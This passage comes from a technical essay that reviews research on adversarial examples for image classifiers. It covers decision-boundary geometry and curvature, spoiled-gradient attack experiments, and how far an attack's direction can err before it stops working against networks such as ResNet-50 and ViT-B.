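If every direction in a subspace succeeds, the attacker could choose any combination of them, including the reverse of a successful one. This requires a boundary on both sides of the image, either because the boundary curves around the image or because other classes lie on the far side. With a cone, the error can be in any of the D dimensions, as long as the total angle stays within the limit. With a successful subspace, the error can be as large as the attacker likes if it stays within the subspace, but the attack may fail if the error leads out of it.

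*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr et al., 2017) estimated the dimension of adversarial perturbations. Its method constructs mutually perpendicular directions that are each partly aligned with a known attack direction, so it counts directions inside a cone. This count can be large even if the boundary is completely flat.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, also object that the method clips pixel values outside the valid range, which changes the vectors' directions. When they repeated the construction on 100 images of handwritten digits, no pair of clipped vectors was exactly perpendicular. This undermines interpreting the count as a dimension, although we can't infer from it how different a corrected count would be.

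### Searching for perpendicular attacks

Paiton and colleagues built their own subspaces without clipping. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then for one perpendicular to both, and so on, always keeping the perturbed image within the valid pixel range. They found 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on adversarial examples of ℓ2 length up to 0.5.

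The table shows the accuracy after a perturbation of a given length along the first or tenth direction. Without a perturbation, accuracy was 95% for the ordinary network and 91% for the adversarially trained one.

| ℓ2 length | Ordinary, first direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
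| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

On the ordinary network, a perturbation must be longer along the tenth direction than along the first, but for a typical image it is less than two and a half times as long. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther away in all the directions tested, but a perturbation of length 2 along the tenth direction still makes the adversarially trained network misclassify most images.

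To see what happens between these directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations within each subspace and searched along each for the boundary. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they added dimensions, but more slowly than the number of dimensions, and mostly over the first few. They conclude that the boundary stays close to the image throughout a large, continuous subspace, and that adversarial examples are not isolated points or the result of sharp spikes in the boundary.

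I think the evidence against isolated points is strong, but the evidence for a subspace that succeeds throughout is weaker. A flat boundary would also produce slow growth, because in an m-dimensional subspace that contains the shortest path to the boundary, the typical distance to the boundary in a random direction grows like √m.

A more serious problem is that Paiton and colleagues report a distance only for directions in which the boundary point is a valid image. In some subspaces, these made up as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the trained one. The excluded boundary points probably tend to be farther away, so the reported distances are likely to be too short on average. Also, half of all directions lead to a single flat boundary, so finding valid boundary points in 40% of them can't establish that the boundary surrounds the image.

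The lengths of the perpendicular directions are more informative. Perturbations of length 0.25 in ten perpendicular directions can all cross a single flat boundary only if it is within 0.25/√10, or about 0.079, of the image. The accuracies in the table imply that for at least 43 of the 100 images, the first direction needed a length of more than 0.1 and the tenth less than 0.25. A single flat boundary can't explain these lengths unless the first perturbation the search found was more than 25% longer than the shortest possible one. A curved boundary would explain them, but so would several flat ones, since CIFAR-10 has nine other classes that an image could be pushed into.

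The search is also greedy: it fixes each direction before looking for the next. A poor early choice affects all later ones, and every distance is only an upper bound. Fifty directions are under 2% of the 3,072 available. On handwritten digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, partly because many pixels are already at the limit of their range.

### What adversarial training does to curvature

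Paiton and colleagues then measured curvature on 50 of the images, using ten directions per image. Common networks consist of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, where curvature is undefined, so they trained versions with smooth activation functions. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The boundary was more curved within the subspaces their search found than within random ones, which fits the 2017 finding that attacks concentrate in curved directions.

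Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of ordinary test images. The difference was larger in the searched subspaces than in random ones. Switching the architecture to WideResNet-70-16 changed the results much less than switching the training method. A flatter boundary is easier to describe with the flat rule, but it isn't necessarily harder to attack. The adversarially trained network is more robust because of the longer distances in the table.

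The two studies of curvature seem to disagree about which way the boundary bends on average. Both report a bias towards negative values near images, but they appear to define the sign in opposite ways. In Fawzi and colleagues' formula, a negative value means that the boundary bends towards the image, which increases the tolerance, whereas in Paiton and colleagues' convention it means that the boundary bends away, which reduces the tolerance.

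Paiton and colleagues also criticise the formulas in earlier work. They tested two on spheres, where the right answer is known, and found large errors. The version with the worst errors omits a step that scales the gradient to length 1, as does the formula printed in the 2017 paper. When the step is included, the remaining error in their test matches the effect of one spurious zero among the curvatures, which is negligible in 3,072 dimensions. The 2017 finding that the boundary curves in a few directions is therefore probably correct if the code included the step. It is still unclear which way the boundary bends on average.

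### Regions that fill the space

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) considers the whole region that a network assigns to a class, rather than the boundary near one image. If that region is thick in nearly every direction, a perturbation that reaches it can be somewhat off in direction and still stay inside. If the region is thin in most directions, almost any error would push the perturbation back out.

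They define a class's region as all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from images of random noise and follow the gradient until the probability is high enough. They then estimate the dimension from how the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal axes, the estimate is

(sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²).

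This measure is 1 if all the variation lies along one axis and D if it is equal along all of them. It was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, gave similarly large regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

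The argument is that a region with so many dimensions comes close to every point, including photographs of other classes. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random point. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. In Paiton and colleagues' search, perturbations of roughly one-seventieth of that length in the first direction fooled the ordinary network on nearly half the images. The model may explain a trend, but it doesn't explain why adversarial perturbations are so small.

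The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The more robust networks had regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust, and these regions were further from random noise. The regions were slightly closer to real photographs than to noise, but that distance also increased with robustness. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same relationship between dimension and robustness. In the most robust networks, samples from the lowest-dimensional classes began to look like the right objects. For example, one network's deer class had a dimension of 80 and produced recognisable deer.

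I find the correlation interesting, but the causal claim doesn't convince me. Robust networks are generally robust because of adversarial training, which could reduce the dimension and increase the distance without one causing the other. The measurement method also produces part of the correlation. Sampling starts from noise, which varies equally in all D dimensions, so if the region is close to the starting points, the samples barely move and keep that high dimension.

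A linear classifier shows more clearly that high dimension isn't enough to make a classifier fragile. Each of its two classes fills one side of a flat boundary and has nearly full dimension by this measure, whether the photographs are close to the boundary or far from it. Low dimension could still be necessary for robustness in networks with many classes, but testing this would require reducing the dimension directly and checking whether robustness follows.

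## How much of the gradient must be right

By the 1/q rule for flat boundaries, an attacker who knows a random fifth of the gradient's signs and guesses the rest needs about five times the budget. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the rule may not hold for them. Two papers tested how much of the gradient an attack needs by corrupting part of a network's true gradient.

### Spoiling a correct gradient

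Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate a black-box attacker's gradient estimate has to be. For each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, they kept the correct sign for k percent of the gradient's entries and chose the other signs at random. They then took one FGSM step with a budget of 0.05, which moves every pixel value up or down by about 13 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, and counted the misclassified images.

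The gradient entries with correct signs were either a random sample (random-k) or the entries with the largest magnitudes (top-k), meaning the pixel values to which the loss is most sensitive. With a random 20% of the signs correct, the network misclassified more than 60% of the images.

In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) repeated the experiment on ImageNet and extended it to CIFAR-10 and to MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They used undefended networks and counted only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The table gives their budgets on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

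| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | standard model from a public attack challenge | standard model from a public attack challenge | Inception v3 |
| Images counted, out of 1,000 | 987 | 962 | 792 |
| ℓ∞ budget | 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.05 |
| ℓ2 budget | 3 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Change per value if the ℓ2 budget is spread evenly | 0.11 | 0.009 | 0.0097 |

Under the ℓ∞ budgets, correct signs for the 30% of gradient entries with the largest magnitudes were enough to fool each of the three networks on about 70% of the images. This isn't directly comparable with the 60% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, because they chose their 20% of entries at random.

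### What 20% means as an angle

If an attacker knows 20% of the signs and guesses the rest, 60% of all signs are right. The cosine between two sign vectors is the share of entries that agree minus the share that disagree, which here is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The attacker's sign vector is therefore about 78 degrees away from the one FGSM would use.

By the 1/q rule, this perturbation should raise the loss about as much as a full-gradient step one fifth its size, which is 0.01, or 2.55 brightness steps. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives error rates of about 63–69% for full-gradient FGSM on ImageNet, with budgets from 2 to 32, apparently in brightness steps. The result of just over 60% roughly fits the rule.

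But this is a weak test of the rule, because the error rate hardly changes while the budget grows sixteenfold. An attacker can lose most of the useful part of a large perturbation with little effect on the error rate. The experiment mainly shows that a single step with an effective budget of 0.01 does nearly as well as a single step ever does.

There is a similar plateau on CIFAR-10. With all signs correct, FGSM fooled 68% of the images under the ℓ2 budget, which allows a change of only about 0.009 per value if spread evenly. It succeeded about as often with the top 30% of signs and a change of 0.047 per value.

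### Why the largest entries count for more

The guessed signs cancel on average, so only the known entries contribute to the gain. The fraction of the full gain that the attack achieves is therefore their share of the gradient's total magnitude. If the known entries are a random fraction q of all entries, their share is q. If they are the largest entries, their share depends on how unequal the magnitudes are. For entries that follow a bell curve centered at zero, the largest fraction q are those more than t standard deviations from zero, where t depends on q, and their share is exp(−t²/2). For the top 30%, t is 1.04 and the share is 58%.

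| Signs known | Signs right, including lucky guesses | Cosine with the true sign vector | Share of the full gain | Angle to the gradient itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 60% | 0.2 | 20% | 81° |
| Top 20% | 60% | 0.2 | 44% | 69° |
| Random 30% | 65% | 0.3 | 30% | 76° |
| Top 30% | 65% | 0.3 | 58% | 62° |
| All | 100% | 1 | 100% | 37° |

The number of correct signs is therefore a poor measure of an attack's accuracy. Using the top 20% of coordinates gives the same number of correct signs and the same cosine between sign vectors as using a random 20%, but raises the loss more than twice as much. The angle between the perturbation and the gradient itself reflects this difference.

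Real gradients need not follow a bell curve. If all the entries had the same magnitude, the top-k and random-k versions would be identical. If a handful of entries held nearly all the magnitude, knowing their signs would be almost as good as knowing the whole gradient. Ilyas and colleagues looked for such a concentration in the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images and found none, either in the pixel values or in two other standard image representations. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly plotted the magnitudes for 1,000 images from each dataset and found that they were mostly similar within an image, with some exceptions. The advantage of the top entries is probably moderate, as the bell curve suggests, but 58% is only a rough figure.

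An attacker normally can't pick out the largest entries without knowing the gradient. However, noise in a gradient estimate mostly flips the signs of entries close to zero, so the correct signs tend to belong to the larger entries. If the true and estimated entries jointly follow a bell curve and the cosine between the two gradients is c, a step along the estimate's signs achieves a fraction c of the full gain, and the proportion of correct signs is ½ + arcsin(c)/π. At a cosine of 0.2, the step achieves a fifth of the full gain with only 56% of the signs correct, compared with 60% in the random-k experiment.

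### A large budget hides the cost of errors

How accurate an attacker must be depends heavily on the budget, so these experiments don't show that attackers need little accuracy in general. With a budget of 0.05 per value, a perturbation on Inception v3 has an ℓ2 length of 25.9, about 80 times the average length of 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner needed to change that network's answer. If the boundary were flat, a perturbation that long could point up to 89 degrees away from the shortest path to it and still succeed.

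Later work on ImageNet often uses a budget of 4/255, less than a third of 0.05. The table uses the 1/q rule to estimate what share of the signs an attacker would have to know at that budget to get the same gain as a full-gradient step of 2/255, the smallest budget in the survey's range. The estimate for the largest entries again relies on a bell curve.

| Budget | Signs needed, random sample | Signs needed, largest entries |
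|---|---|---|
| 12.75/255 (0.05) | 16% | 5% |
| 8/255 | 25% | 10% |
| 4/255 | 50% | 24% |
| 2/255 | 100% | 100% |

No one appears to have tested these predictions. The nearest evidence is the ℓ2 version of Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's experiment, in which each pixel value changed much less. Misclassification dropped significantly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They mention no such drop on ImageNet, where each value changed by 0.0097. That is still more than twice the 0.004 that FGSM needed on average in Carlini and Wagner's experiments.

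### What else could have fooled the network

Some of the 60% may not be due to the attack. Ilyas and colleagues counted the share of 1,000 random images that the network misclassified and do not mention excluding those it got wrong before the attack. In the replication, Inception v3 misclassified 208 of 1,000 images without any perturbation. If the original count included a similar number, and these images stayed misclassified, the attack caused errors on only about half of the others. The correction may be smaller, since Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly excluded such images and describe their ImageNet curve as similar to the original.

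Random signs may fool the network on their own when an image is unusually close to the decision boundary, but this is unlikely to explain most of the 60%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, measured how far ImageNet images had to move along random noise to reach ResNet-50's boundary. The median ℓ2 distance was 46.7 for Gaussian noise and 48.6 for uniform noise. Random signs at a budget of 0.05 have an ℓ2 length of only 19.4 on images of that size, so they would fall well short on a typical image.

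### Sixty per cent is far from chance

An attacker can't reach even a cosine of 0.2 by chance. Inception v3 takes 268,203 input values, so the attacker has to know about 53,600 of the gradient's signs to get a random 20% right. Guessing every sign at random would give about 50% agreement, and a cosine of 0.2 corresponds to 60%, which is more than 100 standard deviations higher.

Even on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, it is hard to guess a direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.1. Liu and colleagues calculate that an even chance of finding one would take about 1.5 × 10^13 random sign vectors (they print it as 1.5^13). Their formula is conservative, and the normal approximation gives about 46 million.

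### One step or many

Ilyas and colleagues infer from their single-step experiment that an attack with many steps would probably also succeed with a largely wrong gradient. This is plausible if each step makes new errors. Suppose the true gradient stays the same from step to step, and each estimate independently has a 60% chance of getting the sign of each component right. A majority vote over 25 estimates gets about 85% of the signs right, and one over 101 gets about 98%. An attack that adds up its steps averages out errors in the same way.

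The gradient changes between steps, but slowly enough that averaging over steps still helps somewhat. Ilyas and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps of a black-box attack. Averaging doesn't help if the same signs are wrong at every step, as can happen when the attacker takes gradients from a substitute model. If 60% of the signs are right in that case, taking more steps doesn't raise that percentage.

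### Targeted attacks and defended networks

Both experiments counted any wrong answer as a success. A single-step targeted attack may fail even with a perfect gradient, as FGSM nearly always did in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

The networks in the replication were also undefended, which probably matters even more. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked some defended networks, but with complete attacks instead of partly spoiled gradients. They cite a best white-box attack that left an adversarially trained MNIST network with 88.56% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. At the same budget, the top 30% of signs fooled the ordinary MNIST network on about 70% of images. A single step with part of the gradient is very unlikely to do better against the defended network than the best attack with full access to the gradient, which caused errors on less than 12% of images. On CIFAR-10, the best white-box attack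 left a similarly trained network with 44.71% accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

Not every defence has this effect. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also attacked an ImageNet network trained to resist perturbations made on substitute models. Their black-box attack raised its error rate from 27% to 91% at a budget of 0.0625. An attacker with a partly wrong gradient might still do well against such a network.

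Nobody appears to have repeated the spoiled-gradient experiment in 2025 or 2026 on transformers, on adversarially trained networks or with smaller ℓ∞ budgets. Liu and colleagues cite the earlier result without rerunning the experiment. They say the signs of the top 20–30% of entries are enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which is somewhat stronger than the replication's result of about 70% for the top 30%. They also don't give the budgets.

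The closest evidence on a defended transformer comes from *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks that use substitute models. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the gradients of defended networks were more similar to those of defended substitutes than to those of ordinary ones. Using a defended substitute made the attacks up to 6.42% more effective, but the best of them still succeeded only 12.5% of the time against the strongest defence, a Swin-L transformer. The comparison doesn't show whether attacks failed because their direction was still too inaccurate or because the decision boundary was too far away for the perturbation budget, in which case a more accurate gradient wouldn't help.

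## How wide the successful region around a finished attack is

The spoiled-gradient experiments introduced errors before the attack took its step, but errors can also arise after the attack has finished. In a different experiment, Rossolini used random noise biased towards the attack's direction to test how far the finished perturbation can change before the attack stops working.

### Noise that leans towards an attack

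The directional perturbation risk is the probability that a model gives a wrong answer when a mix of random noise and a finished attack's direction is added to an image. Each perturbation is the sum of Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for each pixel value, and κv, where v is the attack's direction written as a vector of length 1. This sum is rescaled to the attack's size before it is added to the image. At κ = 0 the perturbation is pure noise. As κ grows, the perturbation approaches the attack, and the risk approaches 1 if the attack itself succeeded.

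The term κv competes with noise whose length is about √D, or 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The average cosine between a draw and the attack is roughly

κ / √(κ² + D),

as Rossolini derives in an appendix. Individual draws typically differ from this average by only about 0.003. For a given κ, practically all draws therefore miss the attack by the same angle, and only the direction of the miss is random.

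The formula converts any κ into the angle between the draws and the attack. At κ = 388 that angle is 45 degrees, and getting it down to 10 degrees requires a κ of about 2,200. Rossolini's curves stop at κ = 300, which the paper treats as highly concentrated, although the draws there are 52 degrees from the attack.

The conversion from κ to an angle depends on the input size. A κ of 18 is 87 degrees on ImageNet but 72 degrees on the smaller images of CIFAR-10. Rossolini gives the fourth root of D as about 19 for ImageNet, which fits 224 by 224 colour images (19.7) better than the 299 by 299 images that some networks use (22.8).

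### An attack that looks for a wide region

Rossolini also built an attack, the directional noisy attack (DN), that looks for a perturbation whose neighbours also fool the model. At each step it draws ten noisy versions of the current perturbation, using the same noise that leans towards the perturbation, and computes the loss gradient at each one. It averages the ten gradients, combines the result with the averages from earlier steps, and uses this to update the perturbation. At the first step there is no perturbation for the noise to lean towards, so the attack samples random points within the budget instead.

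The default concentration for this noise is 100, so the attack computes its gradients about 75 degrees away from the perturbation it is improving. Much higher values make it behave like PGD. Close to the attack direction, the attack was weakest with the concentration set to zero. When the risk was measured with noise-like draws, values below 100 gave almost the same results as each other.

The main experiment used 2,000 random ImageNet validation images and four networks: ResNet-50, WideResNet-101, VGG-16 and the transformer ViT-B. Rossolini estimated the risk from 256 draws for each image, attack and κ, then averaged over the images. The attacks included PGD with 5 and 20 steps, FGSM, and two relatives of FGSM. MI-FGSM takes ten steps and carries momentum between them, while PGN also adds noise and steers towards regions where the loss changes slowly.

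The table gives the results for ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. The angles are calculated from κ and do not come from the paper.

| Attack | Success rate | κ at which average risk reaches 0.25 | Angle from the attack at that κ | Average risk at κ ≈ 19.7 (87°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 99.9% | 68 | 80° | 0.053 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 96.6% | 69 | 80° | 0.056 |
| PGN | 99.7% | 50 | 83° | 0.071 |
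| FGSM | 80.1% | 39 | 84° | 0.117 |
| MI-FGSM | 97.9% | 34 | 85° | 0.113 |
| DN | 95.7% | 31 | 85° | 0.128 |

The order was similar on the other networks. For 20-step PGD, the angle was 81 degrees on VGG-16, 79 on WideResNet-101 and 73 on ViT-B. For DN, the angles on the same three networks were 86, 85 and 81 degrees. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-32 and a budget of 0.5, the angles were 72 degrees for PGD, 78 for FGSM and 83 for the best version of DN.

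DN has the widest region in this table, but MI-FGSM reaches nearly the same κ with ten gradients per image instead of 100.

For 20-step PGD on ResNet-50 under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, κ had to reach 244. This is much higher than 68, but it doesn't by itself show that the region is far narrower, because the ℓ∞ experiment mixes an error in direction with an error in size. The Gaussian noise has to shrink until its largest entry fits the budget, and the largest of its 150,528 entries is more than four times the typical one. The draws are therefore much shorter than the attack in ℓ2 terms. Converting κ = 244 into an angle would leave out this error in size.

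### How much of the attack survives

At 80 degrees from the attack, a draw has 17% of its length along v, and nearly all the rest is random sideways movement. Liu and colleagues' measurements showed that random noise of length 1 is far too short to change ResNet-50's answer on a typical ImageNet image, so the experiment is close to applying the attack at 17% of its strength. By the same calculation, FGSM needed 10% of its strength and DN needed 8%.

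This probably explains why FGSM beats PGD here, even though its success rate as an attack is low. FGSM follows the slope of the loss at the image itself, which is the best guide for a very small step. PGD searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most at the full budget, and its direction may not work well at a sixth of the length.

FGSM's direction doesn't depend on the budget, so if only the forward part of a draw mattered, FGSM would need the same forward distance at a budget of 2.0 as at 1.0. On ResNet-50 the distance rose from 0.10 to 0.13, and it rose similarly on the other two convolutional networks. On ViT-B it fell slightly. Sideways noise therefore makes the attack slightly harder on the convolutional networks, perhaps because their boundaries bend a little away from the image. For 20-step PGD the distance rose much more, from 0.17 to 0.29, as expected for a direction tuned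 to the full budget.

(Five-step PGD hardly changed between the two budgets, for a duller reason. Its steps have length 0.25, so unless it starts from a random point it can't travel further than 1.25.)

For most images, the region around PGD's perturbation is narrower than 80 degrees. When the boundary is nearly flat and the attack points close to the optimal direction, the risk for one image jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 within a few units of κ. An average risk of 0.25 then means that about a quarter of the images fail almost every time and the others almost never. The images that fail are the easy ones, which started close to the boundary.

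The average also includes images on which the attack never worked. FGSM fooled ViT-B on only 40% of images at this budget, so an average risk of 0.25 means that more than half of its successes survive the noise. FGSM would look better on the transformer if the comparison included only successful attacks.

This experiment tests only random errors, which are the mildest kind. A consistent error, such as one caused by using a substitute model, might point towards features that support the correct answer. An 80-degree error of that kind could weaken the attack more than a random one of the same angle.

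### Eighty degrees and "extremely narrow"

Rossolini concludes that PGD exploits "extremely narrow angular neighborhoods". These neighborhoods are narrow as a share of all directions, even at an angle of 80 degrees. By the spherical-cap bound, the cone within 80 degrees of an attack contains a share below 10^-900. The cone within 85 degrees, where DN reaches the same average risk, is also negligible, with a bound of about 10^-200.

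Rossolini judges κ by how close the perturbation is to pure noise, and proposes the fourth root of D as a reference value because the noise still dominates there but the lean towards v is measurable. The choice has some empirical support, since up to roughly this value the images most at risk are still largely those most at risk under pure noise. Beyond it, the match falls off quickly. The paper presents the value as convenient, not optimal. By this standard, a κ of 68 is far from pure noise.

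To judge whether random disturbances will cause the error, the right measure is the share of all directions that the region covers, which is vanishingly small for PGD. The region's angular width matters instead when someone already has an approximate direction.

### Starting from a random direction

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, measured the successful region from outside, by how far an attacker would have to turn from a random direction to find a perturbation that works. They ran a version of PGD that had to stay within a given angle of the random direction, and narrowed the angle by repeated halving until the attack began to fail. They call the average angle adversarial sparsity, and a larger angle means that successful perturbations are scarcer.

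For an undefended ResNet-50 on 224 by 224 images, at the same ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the average angle to an error was 0.194 radians, or 11 degrees. For an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.5, it was 10 degrees. An error was therefore about 11 degrees away from almost any point on the sphere of possible perturbations.

This is consistent with one wide cone. A random direction in high dimensions is almost exactly 90 degrees from the cone's axis, so if the cone's edge is 11 degrees from that direction, the cone extends about 79 degrees from its axis. By the flat-boundary rule, the CIFAR-10 result corresponds to a boundary distance of about 0.09, which is what Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found for a WideResNet on the same images. The ResNet-50 result corresponds to 0.19, about twice their median for that architecture. Part of this gap may come from comparing an average with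 a median, and part from a constrained search that fails to find the nearest error.

The spread between directions is also consistent with a single cone. In that case, the angle should vary by about 0.018 radians between random directions on CIFAR-10, because random directions are not all exactly 90 degrees from the axis. Olivier and Raj report standard deviations below 0.022. Many small regions scattered over the sphere could in principle produce the same average, but there would have to be an extremely large number of them.

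The angle varied much more between images, with a standard deviation of 0.144 radians on the undefended network. Adversarial training raised the average angle to between 0.52 and 0.59 radians on the CIFAR-10 images that remained vulnerable. In the one-cone picture, the cone narrows from about 80 degrees to between 56 and 60 degrees, so a perturbation that still works against a defended network tolerates less error in direction.

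### Noise added on top

In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) added noise to finished adversarial images without rescaling them, so the attack stayed at full strength. They used two classifiers of handwritten digits, one of them linear, and OverFeat, an early ImageNet network. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images with a targeted attack that looks for the smallest distortion, and tested each image 100 times at each noise level. The noise variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the distortion.

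Most adversarial images on OverFeat survived noise as strong as the distortion that created them, and far stronger noise was needed to move them completely out of the wrong region. Tabacof and Valle conclude that adversarial images are not isolated points. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones, and some detectors of adversarial inputs rely on this difference.

At the highest noise level, the total perturbation pointed about 80 degrees away from the original distortion. This differs from an 80-degree error in Rossolini's experiment because the noise was added to the full original distortion. If the boundary is flat, only the component of the noise that points back across it can undo the attack. On OverFeat's inputs, that component is typically about 0.3% of the distortion's length when the noise is as strong as the distortion, and 1.5% at the highest noise level.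 An attack that overshoots the boundary by a few per cent can therefore still succeed at the highest level.

The same reasoning suggests that individual images should switch sharply from surviving nearly every draw of noise to surviving almost none, and that the change should be more gradual on digits, which have only 784 pixels. Tabacof and Valle saw both effects. The reasoning doesn't explain why noise with occasional very large values did more damage on OverFeat than Gaussian noise of equal variance, since the two should be nearly equivalent on a flat boundary.

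### From rare to harmless

One argument that adversarial perturbations pose little practical danger is that successful directions must be rare, because random noise rarely fools a model. An attacker would therefore have to aim accurately, which is difficult outside a laboratory.

The idea that adversarial inputs are rare dates from the start of the field. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such inputs have "extremely low probability" yet lie near virtually every test image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur, and they drew no conclusion about how dangerous the inputs are.

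Good evidence shows that random noise of an attack's size rarely makes a model misclassify an image. Rossolini tried up to 700,000 random perturbations per image and counted the image as misclassified if any one of them changed the answer. The error rate stayed far below that of the attacks until the budget became large. The size of the noise matters, though. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 and measured its errors at 0.1, where the noise has a length of about 5.5. About 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand.

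Successful directions must then be rare, at least for ℓ2 perturbations, because the error rate under uniform noise is the share of directions that succeed. Olivier and Raj say this share is far too small to estimate by random sampling, so they searched with an attack instead.

Successful directions can be rare without an attack having to be aimed accurately. Rarity would require accurate aim if the successful directions were scattered like rational numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes such a case, in which a rule sorts numbers by their sign but gets the rational ones wrong. The rule is right on practically every randomly chosen number, yet there are numbers it gets wrong arbitrarily close to each of them. An attack on it would have no tolerance, since the slightest error would turn a rational number into an irrational one. The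 paper raises the question of why a trained network would learn such a rule.

The measurements above show that networks don't behave this way. A perturbation that has a cosine of only 0.17 with PGD's direction can still fool ResNet-50 on about a quarter of images. Random directions lie about 11 degrees from an error. An attacker still needs some information about the model to get that close, but the information can be poor.

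Even without a flat boundary, errors can be rare under random noise and still be close. Let μ be the share of an image's noisy copies that a model gets wrong. If μ is below one half, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the noise level and Φ is the bell-curve probability from the half-space formula. Ford and colleagues derive this by applying the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to classifiers. For a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible.

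With σ = 0.1, if a model misclassifies one in 3.5 million noisy copies of an image, half of the copies are within 0.5 of an error. On CIFAR-10, the noise is eleven times as long as that distance. A tester who tried a million noisy copies would probably see no errors, yet an attacker could fool the model on half of them with a perturbation of length 0.5. The theorem applies to noisy images and does not bound the distance from the clean image to an error. But the five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the theoretical limit, so they would have had to make fewer errors in noise for errors to be farther from the noisy images.

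The practical danger therefore depends on whether anyone is looking for successful directions and how much effort it takes to find a rough one, not on how rare those directions are.

### When nobody is attacking

The argument is much stronger if the threat is random noise rather than an attacker. An engineer can learn little from PGD's success rate about how often sensor noise will confuse a camera. PGD fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of images, but at the same budget, noise-like draws leaning towards PGD's direction had an average risk of 5%. Ranking the attacks by success rate would mislead the engineer further, because FGSM ranks last by success rate but near the top by average risk. Rossolini studies this risk from noise and does not claim that attackers need precision.

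Other researchers directly measure how likely a random perturbation is to cause an error. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) traces this approach to a 2018 paper by Webb and colleagues, who choose a distribution of perturbations and compute the probability that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) contrasts this with attacks, which search for the worst case and often need the model's gradients. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare training methods by how well predictions hold up under random perturbations.

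Attack success also predicts ordinary mistakes poorly. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) examined errors on a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data. Test errors lay close to the true border between the classes, where people also struggle, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere.

Robustness to attacks doesn't carry over to every natural disturbance. In Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy under most kinds of noise and blur, but cut it from 86% to 55% under the most severe change in contrast. On handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network did worse than an ordinary one even in Gaussian noise, with 78% accuracy instead of 97%. They still see the two kinds of robustness as closely linked, and argue that a model that makes mistakes on corrupted images is already insecure.

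A low risk under uniform noise doesn't mean a classifier is safe from accidental perturbations. Fog, blur and compression change many pixels together, and Franceschi and colleagues' result shows that noise concentrated in the wrong directions reaches the boundary at a much shorter length. Rare errors also add up over many images. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 700,000 images in six and a half hours. Finding no errors in a search of that size only shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about four in a million.

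The model's confidence may help identify the images that random perturbations can disturb. When the draws were close to pure noise, Rossolini found that most high-risk images were ones the model had classified with low confidence, while confident predictions were nearly always stable. This pattern weakened as the draws were biased further towards the attack. At κ = 50, where the draws are still more than 80 degrees from the attack in the ℓ2 case, many confident predictions also failed.

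## Too small and too large: errors in magnitude

Rossolini's noise changed a perturbation's direction but not its length. An error can also change only the length, for example when a later processing step weakens the whole perturbation evenly.

### A reserve of strength

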